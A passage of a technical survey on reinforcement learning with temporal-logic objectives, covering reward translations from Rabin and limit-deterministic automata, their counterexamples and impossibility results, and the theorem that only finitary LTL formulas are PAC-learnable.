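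The theorem is false, although both case studies went well. In a 5-by-5 grid, an agent learned to keep visiting two regions forever while avoiding a third, with rewards of 500 and −500 and γ = 0.98. In a simulated road network with two sets of traffic lights, whose product had 11,840 states, learning improved a controller that came from an inaccurate traffic model, and the new controller often met the specification.

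Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, refuted it with two small environments. The first is a 2-by-2 grid. The agent starts in one corner and can either rest or go. If it goes, it moves along the row with probability p and along the column with probability 1 − p. One neighbouring cell has the label g₀, the other has g₁, and the opposite corner has the label b. The goal is

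(F G g₀ ∨ F G g₁) ∧ G ¬b

The agent can satisfy this with probability 1 by going once and then resting wherever it lands.

The Rabin automaton for this goal has two pairs, one for each resting place. An agent that learns from the reward for g₀ earns nothing by resting at g₁. If it lands there, it moves again, because that may return it to the start for another try, but the move may also take it to the corner labelled b. The highest probability of success is 1/(2 − p) with one pair and 1/(1 + p) with the other. At p = 1/2 both are 2/3, so with either pair the learner gets a policy that fails a third of the time. Changing γ or w_B does not help, because the right pair depends on how the first move turns out and the method fixes the pair before that move.

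### Rewards that arrive at different rates

The second counterexample has only one pair, and its B is empty. It shows a different fault. Whether a run satisfies an LTL formula depends only on whether accepting transitions keep occurring forever, while a sum of rewards also depends on how frequent they are. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is sure to take an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 50 per cent chance of taking one at every step and otherwise never takes one. The second policy collects more reward, even though the first is more likely to satisfy the formula.

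The same fault affects a scheme that uses no Rabin pairs. Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, start from an automaton with several accepting sets F₁ to F_f, all of which it must visit infinitely often. The learner keeps a list 𝔸, called the accepting frontier, of the sets it still has to visit. Its reward is

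R = r if the next automaton state is in a set on the list 𝔸, and 0 otherwise

for some fixed r > 0. Each visit removes a set from the list, and once the agent has visited them all the list fills up again. The agent therefore can't collect reward by returning to one easy set while ignoring the others.

Hasanbeig and colleagues state that a policy that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards also maximises the satisfaction probability. Their appendix discusses an example, adapted from Hahn and colleagues, in which this depends on the probabilities. The goal is G F a and the agent chooses once between two actions. Going right leads with probability 1 − ν to a place where a holds at every step, and with probability ν to a place where it never does. Going left always leads into a loop where a holds at every third step. Left satisfies the formula with probability 1 and right with probability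 1 − ν. Their discounted values are

right: (1 − ν)·r/(1 − γ)
left: γ²·r/(1 − γ³)

so left scores higher only if

γ²/(1 + γ + γ²) > 1 − ν

The left side stays below 1/3 for every γ below 1. At ν = 0.7, a discount factor above about 0.90 gives the correct choice, and at ν = 0.67 it has to be above about 0.99. At ν = 0.5, when going right fails half the time, no discount factor below 1 works.

Hasanbeig and colleagues reply that their algorithm learns in episodes and so can use γ = 1. Their calculation adds n terms for each action, but n terms take 3n steps on the left and n steps on the right. In episodes of equal length N, left earns about N·r/3 and right earns (1 − ν)·N·r on average, so at ν = 0.5 the agent still goes right. The proof of the general claim has the same gap because it treats the discounted reward as a constant multiple of the satisfaction probability. The two actions have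 different constants because their rewards arrive at different rates.

The scheme can still be useful when satisfaction probability cannot distinguish between policies. In one experiment, a robot on a 10-by-10 grid had to keep photographing a moving target and uploading the pictures without ever hitting an obstacle. Its controls were so noisy that any policy that kept travelling would eventually hit one. Every policy therefore had zero probability of satisfying the formula, and all ranked equally, as they did for the robot that was bound to get wet. The frontier reward is still higher for policies that visit more of the accepting sets, and after 800,000 episodes the learner had found such a policy.

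### A lottery at every accepting transition

Hahn and colleagues repaired both faults in the same 2018 paper, by changing the automaton and then the reward.

Their automaton is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. It has an initial part and a final part, and all accepting transitions are in the final part. Once the automaton enters the final part, it stays there and behaves deterministically. The only choice is when to jump to the final part and which state to jump to. For F G up, the automaton waits in its initial state until it jumps to a state that allows only up. The jump amounts to a guess that the pendulum will stay upright from then on. If the pendulum falls after the jump, the automaton enters a trap and never accepts.

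In the product, this guess becomes an extra action. An agent that jumps too early fails in that episode but can jump later in the next one. In the 2-by-2 grid, the agent can move first and see where it lands before committing to g₀ or g₁. This removes the fault in the first counterexample.

*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019) points out that not every automaton of this type is suitable. Suppose the formula is F G a ∨ F G ¬a, and a coin toss after the first step decides whether a holds at every later step or at none. Every trajectory satisfies the formula, but an automaton that has to choose between the two halves before the toss accepts only half the time. An automaton is "good for MDPs" if, in every environment, the highest probability of acceptance in the product equals the highest probability of satisfying the formula. Standard translations from LTL produce automata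 with this property.

The new reward depends on a parameter ζ between 0 and 1. Hahn and colleagues add a target state t to the product and change every accepting transition as follows:

- with probability 1 − ζ, the agent goes to t and stays there;
- with probability ζ, it moves as it would have done before.

The learner then maximises the probability of reaching t, which it can do with a reward of 1 at t and 0 everywhere else. Each accepting transition has a fixed chance of leading to t, so an agent that takes accepting transitions forever eventually reaches t with probability 1, whether it takes one at every step or at every tenth step. In the example with ν, left reaches t with probability 1 and right with probability 1 − ν, so the agent goes left for every ζ.

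The remaining error comes from tickets that the agent draws before it settles. For a policy π, let a(π) be the probability of taking accepting transitions forever, p(π) the probability of reaching t, and f(π) the expected number of accepting transitions before the trajectory settles in its final region. Then

a(π) ≤ p(π) ≤ a(π) + (1 − ζ)·f(π)

The lower bound holds because every trajectory that accepts in the original product reaches t. The upper bound holds because each early ticket adds at most 1 − ζ to the chance of reaching t on a trajectory that does not accept. Let f_max be the largest value of f over all states and all deterministic Markovian policies of the product, and let Δ be the gap in a between an optimal policy of this kind and the best suboptimal one. If (1 − ζ)·f_max < Δ, then p exceeds a by less than Δ for each of these policies, so maximising p also maximises a.

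Both f_max and Δ depend on the unknown transition probabilities. An example with two options, again with the goal G F a, shows how much this matters.

1. The first option satisfies the formula with probability 1/2 and otherwise leads straight to a dead end.
2. The second leads to a state where a holds, but at every step the agent has a probability q of falling from there into the dead end.

If q is above zero, the agent falls sooner or later, and the second option satisfies the formula with probability 0. Let x be its probability of reaching t. Every step in that state is an accepting transition, so

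x = (1 − ζ) + ζ(1 − q)x, which gives x = (1 − ζ)/(1 − ζ + ζq)

The first option reaches t with probability 1/2, so the learner chooses correctly only if ζ > 1/(1 + q). This threshold is about 0.990 at q = 0.01 and about 0.9999 at q = 0.0001. For any fixed ζ, there is a q small enough that the learner picks an option worth 0 over one worth 1/2. Always avoiding the second option would also fail, since at q = 0 that option satisfies the formula with probability 1.

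A learner that knows p_min, the smallest non-zero transition probability, can bound f_max and choose ζ accordingly, at least if a near-optimal policy is good enough. Without such knowledge, no one can tell whether a given ζ is high enough.

The exception is when some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. Every ζ then works in theory, because a policy reaches t with probability 1 only if it satisfies the formula with probability 1. In practice, learning can still need a high ζ. In a model by Hahn and colleagues, one action leads through a chain of accepting transitions to a dead end, and another leads through a chain with no accepting transitions to a region where the formula holds forever. If the first chain had 20 accepting transitions, the bad action would reach t with probability 1 − ζ²⁰. This is 0.999999 at ζ = 0.5, which a learner cannot tell from 1, but 0.18 at ζ = 0.99.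 When they ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, the two actions looked equally good at low values of ζ. As ζ rose, the learner switched abruptly to the good one.

The experiments tested the method on 21 models, and a model checker with full access to the probabilities confirmed the results. In 19 of the models the best satisfaction probability is 1, so in theory any ζ would have worked. The experiments therefore give little evidence about how hard it is to find a good ζ when the best probability is lower.

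With a high ζ, the agent needs very long episodes before it sees any reward, because its chance of winning at each accepting transition is small (for example, 0.0001).

### Two discount factors

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reward accepting states directly, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a lottery win. They also use a limit-deterministic automaton. If B is the set of accepting states in the product, their reward R_B and discount factor Γ_B are

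R_B(s) = 1 − γ_B if s is in B, and 0 otherwise
Γ_B(s) = γ_B if s is in B, and γ otherwise

The score of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the discount factors of all the states before it:

κ(w) = R_B(w[0]) + Γ_B(w[0])·R_B(w[1]) + Γ_B(w[0])·Γ_B(w[1])·R_B(w[2]) + …

Suppose γ = 1, so that discounting happens only at the accepting states B. A trajectory that visits B exactly b times then scores 1 − γ_B^b. A trajectory that visits B infinitely often scores 1, and if γ_B is close to 1, one that stops after a few visits scores close to 0. The average score is then close to the probability of satisfying the goal.

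With γ below 1, the steps between accepting states also cost something, and Bozkurt and colleagues need this cost to vanish faster than the reward. As γ approaches 1, they require

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0

Their experiments used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. With these values, a loop that passes through B every tenth step scores about 0.99, measured from B. If both factors were 0.99, the same loop would score about 0.10, and the agent would again prefer frequent rewards to guaranteed ones.

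They prove that the value of each policy tends to its satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1, and that above some threshold γ′ every optimal policy for the reward is also optimal for the formula. The proof defines γ′ using the smallest positive difference between the satisfaction probabilities of two policies. That difference depends on the environment, so the theorem shows that a threshold exists but doesn't give a way to find it.

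Below the threshold, the agent can misjudge accepting states in two ways. If γ_B is too low, it overrates accepting states that it will eventually lose. In the example with two options, the second option's score is the same as before, with γ_B replacing ζ. At q = 0.0001 and γ_B = 0.99, that score is about 0.99, so the agent prefers the second option to the first, even though the second satisfies the formula with probability 0. If γ is too low, the agent underrates accepting states that it takes a long time to reach again. For example, an agent that has a probability of 0.0001 per step of returning to B after each visit satisfies the formula with probability 1, but its score is only about 0.1 even with γ = 0.99999.

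The published experiments avoid these extremes. In one, a robot in a grid had to reach a safe cell and stay there without entering an unsafe one, and each move went sideways with probability 0.2. The shortest route had a 0.2 probability of taking it into an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned a detour without this risk. In the other, a robot had to go back and forth between a baby and a charger, and alert an adult if the baby woke up. The automaton for this task had 47 states and the product had 940.

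*Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) shows that, in the ζ construction, the probability of reaching t equals (1 − ζ) times the expected number of accepting transitions before the agent gets there. The learner can therefore drop the lottery and receive a reward of 1 for the first accepting transition, ζ for the second, ζ² for the third and so on. Up to a constant factor, this is the two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues with γ_B = ζ and γ = 1. It has one parameter instead of two and gives rewards earlier than the lottery does.

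However, Bozkurt and colleagues have a reason to keep γ below 1. Q-learning makes the value of each state consistent with the values of the states that follow it, and without discounting, many different sets of values can be consistent. In the charging robot's hall, waiting leads back to the hall, so the hall's value V only has to satisfy V = max(V, 0.8). The correct solution is 0.8, but 0.9 and 1 also satisfy the equation. If the learner starts with every value at 1, experience of waiting will never lower the value of waiting. A γ below 1 leaves only one solution, but it adds a second parameter to set.

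No choice of reward formula removes the threshold from either scheme. Alur and colleagues later proved that no translation into discounted reward preserves optimality in every environment, even for reachability. Other work, such as *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), uses average reward instead.

### Why Rabin automata need extra memory

The 2018 counterexamples refuted one way of deriving rewards from Rabin pairs but left open whether a better rule exists. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* that no better rule exists if the reward depends only on the automaton's transitions and a fixed set of parameters. They call such a rule a memoryless translation. The parameters may differ between environments, so the result holds even if the designer knows all the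 probabilities and tunes the rewards to them.

The reason is easiest to see in an example. An agent repeatedly leaves a hub through a left or a right door and comes back, and its goal is to give up at least one of the doors for good:

F G ¬left ∨ F G ¬right

A deterministic Rabin automaton for this formula has three states, which record whether the last label was left, right or neither. One of its pairs allows only finitely many visits to left, and the other only finitely many visits to right.

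Suppose a coin toss places the agent in one of two buildings, each with its own hub. In the first building, it must commit either to using the left door every time or to alternating between the doors. In the second, it must commit either to using the right door every time or to alternating. It satisfies the formula with probability 1 if it never alternates.

Let a round trip through the left door earn α in total and a round trip through the right door earn β. These numbers are the same in both buildings, because the automaton goes through the same transitions. With average reward, and trips of equal length, the agent makes the right choice in both buildings only if

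α > (α + β)/2 and β > (α + β)/2

The first inequality means that α > β and the second that β > α, so no values of α and β satisfy both. Discounting leads to the same contradiction. Alternating combines two kinds of trip and can't score lower than repeating the worse kind forever.

At the hub, the automaton's state does not record which door the agent used last, so its transitions do not show when the agent changes doors. With extra memory to record the last door, the reward could penalise each change. A parity automaton, another deterministic type that can express every LTL formula, contains enough memory for a correct reward, but converting a Rabin automaton into a parity automaton can increase the number of states by a factorial factor. A limit-deterministic automaton gets its memory from the agent's guess. Once the agent has jumped to the state for "no more left", the automaton's state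 records that commitment.

The general theorem concerns the sets of states that an automaton can visit infinitely often. If a memoryless translation exists, any union of accepting sets must also be accepting, provided the automaton can visit the whole union infinitely often, and the same must hold for rejecting sets. The proof takes policies that each settle in one accepting set, so all are optimal. For the objectives the theorem covers, choosing at random between optimal policies at each step is also optimal. The random policy visits all of the sets infinitely often, so their union must be accepting. Rabin automata always meet this condition for rejecting sets but not always for accepting ones. In the example, "hub and left" and "hub and right" are both accepting, but their union is rejecting.

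Another argument uses the formula's negation, which here requires the agent to use both doors forever. If a discounted reward ranked policies correctly for the formula, the same reward with its sign reversed would rank them correctly for the negation. But a discounted reward always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and Markovian, and such a policy takes the same door on every visit to the hub, so it cannot satisfy the negation.

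The theorem also rules out memoryless translations for the type of automaton that Hasanbeig and colleagues use, which must visit several accepting sets infinitely often. With such an automaton, the agent may need to act differently in the same product state depending on which set it visited last. Their frontier list records this information, but the agent can use it to choose actions only if the learner treats the list as part of the state.

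## The theorem that only finitary formulas are learnable in every environment (2021–2022)

Each of the reward schemes for LTL has a parameter whose correct value depends on transition probabilities that the learner does not know. Yang and colleagues proved in 2021 that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, so no reward scheme can make non-finitary formulas PAC-learnable. They presented the result at the IJCAI conference in 2022.

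The theorem concerns only the number of samples, so it applies to every learning algorithm, including those that use no rewards and those with unlimited computing time. Its negative half also holds when the learner has a generative model. For any non-finitary formula and any rule that computes a number of samples from ε, δ, |S| and |A|, there is an environment in which that number is too small.

Before this theorem, Littman and colleagues had described an environment in which learners fail at one particular goal, and specialists knew that average reward has no PAC guarantee without further assumptions. The theorem covers every non-finitary formula.

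### Two mirrored environments

The proof starts with two small environments, M₁ and M₂. Both have three states: a start g, a target h and a trap q. The agent has two actions, a₁ and a₂, and the goal is F h.

- In M₁, a₁ leads from g to h with probability p, and a₂ leads from g to q with probability p.
- In M₂, a₁ leads from g to q with probability p, and a₂ leads from g to h with probability p.

In both environments, the agent otherwise stays at g, and it can never leave h or q. The best policy is to always choose a₁ in M₁ and a₂ in M₂. Each policy reaches h with probability 1, however small p is, although at p = 0.000001 this takes a million steps on average.

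No policy is good in both environments. At every step the agent leaves g with probability p, whichever action it takes, so it leaves sooner or later with probability 1, and the time of leaving has the same distribution in M₁ and M₂. In M₁ the agent ends up at h exactly when its last action at g was a₁, and in M₂ exactly when it was a₂. For every policy π, therefore,

V₁(π) + V₂(π) = 1

where V₁ and V₂ are the values in M₁ and M₂. If ε is below 1/2, an ε-optimal policy needs a value above 1/2, so π can be ε-optimal in at most one of the two. Memory does not help. While the agent waits at g, it learns nothing about which environment it is in, and once it leaves, the outcome is final.

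Suppose a learner has drawn N samples, and every sample from g has led back to g. These data are equally likely in M₁ and M₂, so the learner chooses its policy the same way in both. Let ζ₁ and ζ₂ be the probabilities, given such data, that this policy is ε-optimal in M₁ and in M₂. Since each policy is ε-optimal in at most one environment, ζ₁ + ζ₂ ≤ 1, so at least one of ζ₁ and ζ₂ is 1/2 or less.

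The probability that N samples contain no exit from g is at least (1 − p)^N. In one of the environments, then, the learner fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N. The PAC guarantee allows a failure probability of at most δ, so

½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, which gives N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

The inequality turns round in the last step because log(1 − p) is negative. For δ = 0.1, the bound gives these numbers:

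| p | Samples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 161 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million |

For small p the bound is close to log(1/(2δ))/p, so it grows in proportion to 1/p. Lowering δ has a much smaller effect. At p = 0.01, lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the bound from 161 to 619.

Every environment in the table has three states and two actions, so a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ, |S| and |A| would be the same for all of them. Any such number is too small when p is small enough, so F h is not PAC-learnable. For example, after a billion samples at p = 10⁻¹², the learner has about a 0.1 per cent chance of having seen even one exit. Because the number of samples needed grows without limit as p shrinks, F h also fails the looser test in Yang's thesis, which accepts any finite N.

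The argument requires ε and δ to be below 1/2. A learner that picks one of two actions by tossing a coin is right half the time without any samples, which satisfies δ = 1/2. Adding actions removes this guarantee. With 100 actions, there can be 100 environments, each with a different action that leads to h while all others lead to q. The values of any policy across these environments again add up to 1, so a learner that has seen no exit has an average success probability of at most 1 per cent in at least one of them.

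A learner that chooses when to stop, instead of fixing N in advance, cannot have the guarantee either. Suppose it samples until it sees an exit. In M₁ and M₂ this takes at most 1/p samples from g on average, and one exit shows which action is right. But in a third environment, M₀, both actions always lead back to g, so the learner never stops, even though every policy has value 0 there and any output would be acceptable. If the learner has a rule for giving up, it gives up in M₀ after some number of samples. For small enough p, it will then nearly always give up in M₁ and M₂ too, before it has seen an exit.

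### From one formula to every non-finitary formula

Learners also fail on the same pair when the goal is the safety formula G ¬q. The agent avoids q forever exactly when it reaches h, except on trajectories that stay at g forever, which have probability 0. For other formulas, Yang and colleagues put different labels on the states and lengthen the paths between them. They take the labels from what they call an uncommittable word, where a word is a sequence of labels.

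Take an infinite word that starts with a finite part w_a and then repeats a finite part w_b forever. Suppose φ is true of it. The word is uncommittable if there are finite words w_c and w_d such that φ is false of

w_a w_b … w_b w_c w_d w_d w_d …

for every number of repetitions of w_b. A word of which φ is false is uncommittable if the same exit makes φ true. In both cases the loop w_b can continue for as long as one likes, and the same exit still reverses the verdict.

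| Formula | Repeated forever | Verdict | Exit | Verdict after the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F goal | no goal | False | goal | True |
| G ¬water | dry | True | water | False |
| G F check | check | True | no more checks | False |
| F G up | up | True | down for good | False |
| F goal ∧ G ¬water | dry, at the flag | True | water | False |

A finitary formula has no uncommittable words, because once w_a and the repetitions of w_b fill the first H entries, no exit can change whether the formula is satisfied.

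The formula G(request → F grant), which requires every request to be eventually granted, shows how to turn an uncommittable word into an environment. Let w_b be "request, grant". The formula is true if this loop repeats forever, but exiting the loop with a request that is never granted makes it false, however many loops came before. The environment is a server that alternates between a request state and a grant state. In the grant state, an operator chooses between two settings. With probability 1 − p, the server moves on to the next request whichever setting was chosen. With probability p, one setting makes it grant every later request, and the other makes it hang permanently on the next one. The mirrored environment swaps the effects of the two settings.

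This pair has six states and behaves like M₁ and M₂. The server eventually leaves the first loop with probability 1, and the formula is then true exactly when the server has entered the good region. A learner that has seen neither kind of exit cannot tell the two settings apart.

The general construction works the same way. A chain of states carries the labels w_a and then w_b, and the last state of w_b is the decision point. From there the agent returns to the start of w_b with probability 1 − p. With probability p it leaves, and its action decides which of two regions it enters. If φ is true of the uncommittable word, the good region repeats w_b forever, and the bad region has w_c followed by w_d repeated forever. If φ is false of the word, the two regions swap labels. Either way, the probability that a policy satisfies φ equals the probability that it reaches the good region, so the bound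 log(2δ)/log(1 − p) applies here too. Samples from other states do not help, because their transitions are the same in both environments. The number of states depends only on the formula, so p can shrink while everything that N may depend on stays fixed.

It remains to show that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable word. König's lemma already gives a sequence on which an observer stays undecided forever, but that sequence might never repeat, and reversing the verdict might need a different continuation at every step. Building an environment with finitely many states requires a loop and a single exit that works after any number of rounds.

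Yang and colleagues find both in a deterministic Rabin automaton for the formula. A cycle in the automaton is a path that returns to its starting state and may pass through some states several times. It is accepting if it avoids Bᵢ and visits Gᵢ for some pair (Bᵢ, Gᵢ), and rejecting otherwise. Repeating an accepting cycle forever makes the formula true, and repeating a rejecting cycle forever makes it false.

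Suppose φ is not a guarantee property. The claim is that some path from the automaton's start state leads to an accepting cycle, and another path leads from that cycle to a rejecting cycle. If this were false, there would be two possibilities.

- The automaton has no accepting cycle within reach. Then φ is always false, which makes it finitary and therefore a guarantee property.
- It has some, but none of them leads to a rejecting cycle. Then φ is certain to be true as soon as the automaton enters a state on an accepting cycle, and every sequence that satisfies φ reaches such a state. Some finite prefix therefore confirms φ whenever it is true, so φ is again a guarantee property.

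Both contradict the assumption, so the path exists. The labels on the path to the accepting cycle form w_a, those on one round of that cycle form w_b, those on the path from there to the rejecting cycle form w_c, and those on one round of the rejecting cycle form w_d. Each round of w_b returns the automaton to the same state, so w_c leads to the rejecting cycle no matter how many times w_b is repeated.

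If φ is not a safety property, then ¬φ is not a guarantee property, so the construction above gives an uncommittable word for ¬φ. The same word is uncommittable for φ, with true and false exchanged. A formula is finitary exactly when it is both a guarantee and a safety property, so every non-finitary formula fails to be at least one of these and therefore has an uncommittable word. This completes the negative half of the theorem.

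### Why finitary formulas are learnable

For the positive half, Yang and colleagues turn a finitary formula into an ordinary reward problem with a fixed number of steps.

1. They translate φ into a deterministic finite automaton, which reaches a verdict within H entries.
2. They combine the automaton with the environment in a product MDP. The agent earns a reward of 1 when the automaton enters its accepting state and 0 at every other time. A trajectory that satisfies φ thus earns 1 in total and any other earns 0, so the expected total equals the satisfaction probability.
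3. No trajectory earns anything after the horizon H. The learner can therefore reset after H steps and maximise the undiscounted sum of rewards up to that point.

Unlike the reward schemes for non-finitary formulas, this translation is exact and has no parameter to tune. An algorithm with a PAC guarantee for rewards over H steps already existed. Christoph Dann and colleagues had published one, called ORLC, in 2019. It needs a number of sampled transitions of the order of

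(|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε)·log(1/δ)

up to logarithmic factors. Dann and colleagues count episodes, and Yang and colleagues multiply by H to count transitions. Here |S| is the number of states in the product, which is the number of environment states times the size of the automaton. The automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but for a given formula its size is a constant.

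The transition probabilities do not appear in this bound, but the bound is still large when the deadline is long. For "reach the goal within H steps", the automaton has to count up to H, so its size also grows with H, and the two terms grow as H⁴ and H⁶.

The mirrored environments show why a deadline makes such a difference. Change the goal from F h to F≤100 h, "reach h within 100 steps". At p = 0.0001, even the best policy succeeds with probability only

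1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995

No policy succeeds with probability above 0.01, so for ε = 0.1 every policy is ε-optimal, including one that always heads for the trap. The learner will probably not sample an exit in its first few thousand samples, but it doesn't need to, because a transition that rare has little effect on the probability of success within 100 steps.

For this pair, 1,528 samples of g are enough to meet the guarantee for ε = δ = 0.1, whatever p is. One action can be more than 0.1 worse than the other only if 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ is above 0.1, that is, if p is above about 0.00105. For any such p, a learner that samples g 1,528 times, and tosses a coin if it sees no exit, chooses the wrong action with probability at most 0.1. For any smaller p, both actions are acceptable.

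This number grows in proportion to the deadline. With a million steps to reach h, the same learner needs about 15 million samples because much rarer exits matter, and with no deadline, every exit matters, however rare it is.

### An experiment with fifteen algorithms

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the number of samples that existing algorithms need depends on the transition probabilities. They combined five reward schemes, from papers by Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues, with three standard learning methods: Q-learning and its relatives Double Q-learning and SARSA(λ). They ran the resulting fifteen algorithms on two tasks.

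The first task was F h in one of the mirrored environments, with five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. The second was F goal in a gridworld adapted from Sadigh and colleagues, with trap cells that the agent can never leave. On the other cells, each move has probability p of failing and leaving the agent in place, and p ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. The sample sizes ranged from 3,540 to 90,000, and up to 150,000 for algorithms that needed longer.

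Each algorithm thus had 105 combinations of p and sample size on each task. For each combination, Yang and colleagues estimated the probability that the learned policy was within ε = 0.1 of the best, repeating the whole training until the standard deviation of the estimate was at most 0.01. They then found how many samples each algorithm needed to produce a near-optimal policy in 90 per cent of trainings.

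On the first task, using Q-learning and the two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, the success rate rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve for every p. The curve lies further to the right for smaller p. The other algorithms and the gridworld gave similar results. Someone training an agent in an unknown environment cannot tell which curve applies, and so cannot tell how far along it the training is.

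Yang and colleagues say that the number of samples grows exponentially as p decreases. But their lower bound grows only as 1/p, and on this task a learner that waits for one exit needs only a constant multiple of 1/p samples. They probably call the growth exponential because each value of p is smaller than the one before by the same factor, so even growth proportional to 1/p multiplies the number of samples by a fixed factor at every step.

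The theorem holds without this experiment because its proof covers all algorithms. The experiment adds evidence that the dependence on p already appears at moderate probabilities. But the algorithms also succeed in it. Yang and colleagues chose the learning rates and exploration settings so that all fifteen would converge within 100,000 steps, and at p = 0.001 the lower bound for a 90 per cent success rate is only 1,609 samples.

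### Parallel results by Alur and colleagues

While Yang and colleagues' paper was under review, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved a similar result in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. They showed that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety goals.

Their proof also uses a pair of environments. An agent starts in a dry room and can stay there or move to a second room, from which it cannot return. In the first environment, the first room stays dry forever, while the second floods with a small probability at every step. In the second environment, the first room floods and the second is safe. A policy that does well in the first environment must stay in the first room forever with high probability, but an agent following that policy in the second environment almost certainly ends up in a flooded room. If floods are rare enough,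 the learner sees none during training and cannot tell the two environments apart.

The two theorems differ in several ways.

- **Formulas.** Alur and colleagues show that one safety goal is not learnable, which is enough to rule out an algorithm for the whole class. Yang and colleagues show it for each non-finitary formula separately, so only their theorem draws the exact line between learnable and unlearnable formulas. The safety goals of Alur and colleagues are also narrower, since they restrict each state on its own, as G ¬water does.
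- **Guarantee.** Yang and colleagues ask for one good policy after N samples. In the definition of Alur and colleagues, the algorithm runs forever and outputs a policy after every step, and with high probability at most N of these policies may fail to be ε-optimal. The bad policies can come late, so a bound on their number does not show when it is safe to stop.
- **Sampling.** Alur and colleagues consider learners that can only take steps and reset, whereas Yang and colleagues also allow a generative model.

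Yang and colleagues consider the differences in guarantee and sampling inessential, and expect each proof to carry over to the other setting.

Alur and colleagues also explain why translating LTL into rewards is difficult. They consider reward machines, which are reward functions that use a finite automaton as memory. A translation may use the states, actions, labels and formula, but not the transition probabilities. It preserves optimality if every policy that is optimal for the reward is also optimal for the formula. They prove that no optimality-preserving translation into discounted rewards exists, even for reachability or safety.

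For reachability, suppose an agent chooses between action a₁, which leads straight to the target, and action a₂, which leads to a waiting state. At first, a₁ always succeeds and the agent can never leave the waiting state, so a correct reward must give a₁ the higher score by some margin. Now suppose a₁ has a tiny probability of failing permanently, and the agent has a tiny probability of moving from the waiting state to the target at each step. Under the formula, a₂ is now better because it reaches the target with probability 1. But the scores have hardly changed, because a₁ rarely fails, and the agent usually leaves the waiting state so late that discounting has removed almost all the value of what follows. The reward therefore still gives a₁ the higher score, which is now wrong. The argument does not assume that the reward has finite memory, so it also covers rewards that depend on the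 entire history.

Average reward, by contrast, can express both reachability and safety goals. A machine that gives a reward of 0 at each step before the agent reaches the target and 1 at each step after has a long-run average of 1 on successful trajectories and 0 on the rest. Its average reward therefore equals the satisfaction probability, and a similar machine works for safety. This does not make the goals learnable, because average reward can express safety goals and so has no PAC algorithm either.

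For G F b, Alur and colleagues prove that no single average-reward machine that reads only labels works in every environment, again because the reward depends on how often b holds. If b is rare enough under a policy that is certain to keep reaching it, a policy that leads to constant b with probability 0.99, and to a dead end otherwise, has a higher expected reward. Alur and colleagues leave open whether a translation could succeed by building a different machine for each set of states and actions.

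Their remaining negative result concerns schemes that, like the lottery of Hahn and colleagues, change the environment as well as the reward. It depends on a property called robustness. A goal is robust if an optimal policy for a slightly inaccurate model of an environment is still nearly optimal in the environment itself. Unlike discounted rewards, safety goals are not robust.

To see why, suppose an agent in a dry room has the goal G ¬water. The room never floods, and the only door leads straight into water, so staying has value 1 and leaving has value 0. Now change the probabilities by 0.001, so that the room floods with probability 0.001 at each step and the door leads to a place that is dry forever with probability 0.001. Staying forever now has value 0, and leaving at once has value 0.001. Leaving at once is the best policy in the changed environment, but it has value 0 in the original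 one, however small the change is.

Alur and colleagues call a reduction robust if every policy close enough to optimal for the new problem yields a nearly optimal policy for the old one. They prove that no robust reduction leads from safety goals to discounted rewards, at least if each step in the new environment uses at most one step in the old. The reduction cannot use the transition probabilities, so it treats the original and the changed room alike and produces two new problems that are also very close. If the reduction were robust, an optimal policy for the new problem built from the changed room would be nearly optimal for the one built from the original room. Translated back, this policy would have to leave the room in one case and be nearly optimal in the other, which is impossible.

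A policy that scores well on the translated reward may therefore do badly on the original goal. PAC algorithms for discounted rewards find only nearly optimal policies, and a reduction that is not robust does not guarantee that these policies do well on the formula.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The theorem requires a guarantee that holds in every environment, so its proof can choose p after N is fixed, making learning as difficult as possible. Real environments are not chosen this way. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that existing algorithms have worked well in practice, even with continuous states. They suggest that realistic environments may have additional structure that makes learning possible, and that researchers need better measures for analysing their algorithms.

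Learning can therefore succeed despite the theorem. If p is 0.01 in the mirrored environments, a few hundred samples are enough to find the right action, but the theorem implies that no one can know in advance that they will be enough.

But discounted rewards and finitary formulas both meet a worst-case standard, so the standard is not too strict in itself. If the agent in the mirrored environments gets a reward of 1 when it reaches h, and γ is 0.99, then at p = 0.000001 the best policy is worth about 0.0001. Every policy is therefore nearly optimal, and the guarantee holds easily. Yang later attributed such cases to the continuity of the objective, which formalizes the idea that distant rewards count for less.

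A rare event is enough to make an environment difficult if the agent cannot undo it and its outcome depends on what the agent was doing. Many of the failures that designers want a safety formula to exclude are of this kind, such as a part that breaks under one way of driving a machine but not another. G ¬failure forbids even a failure that happens once in ten million steps, and a long test without failures is only weak evidence about such a rare event.

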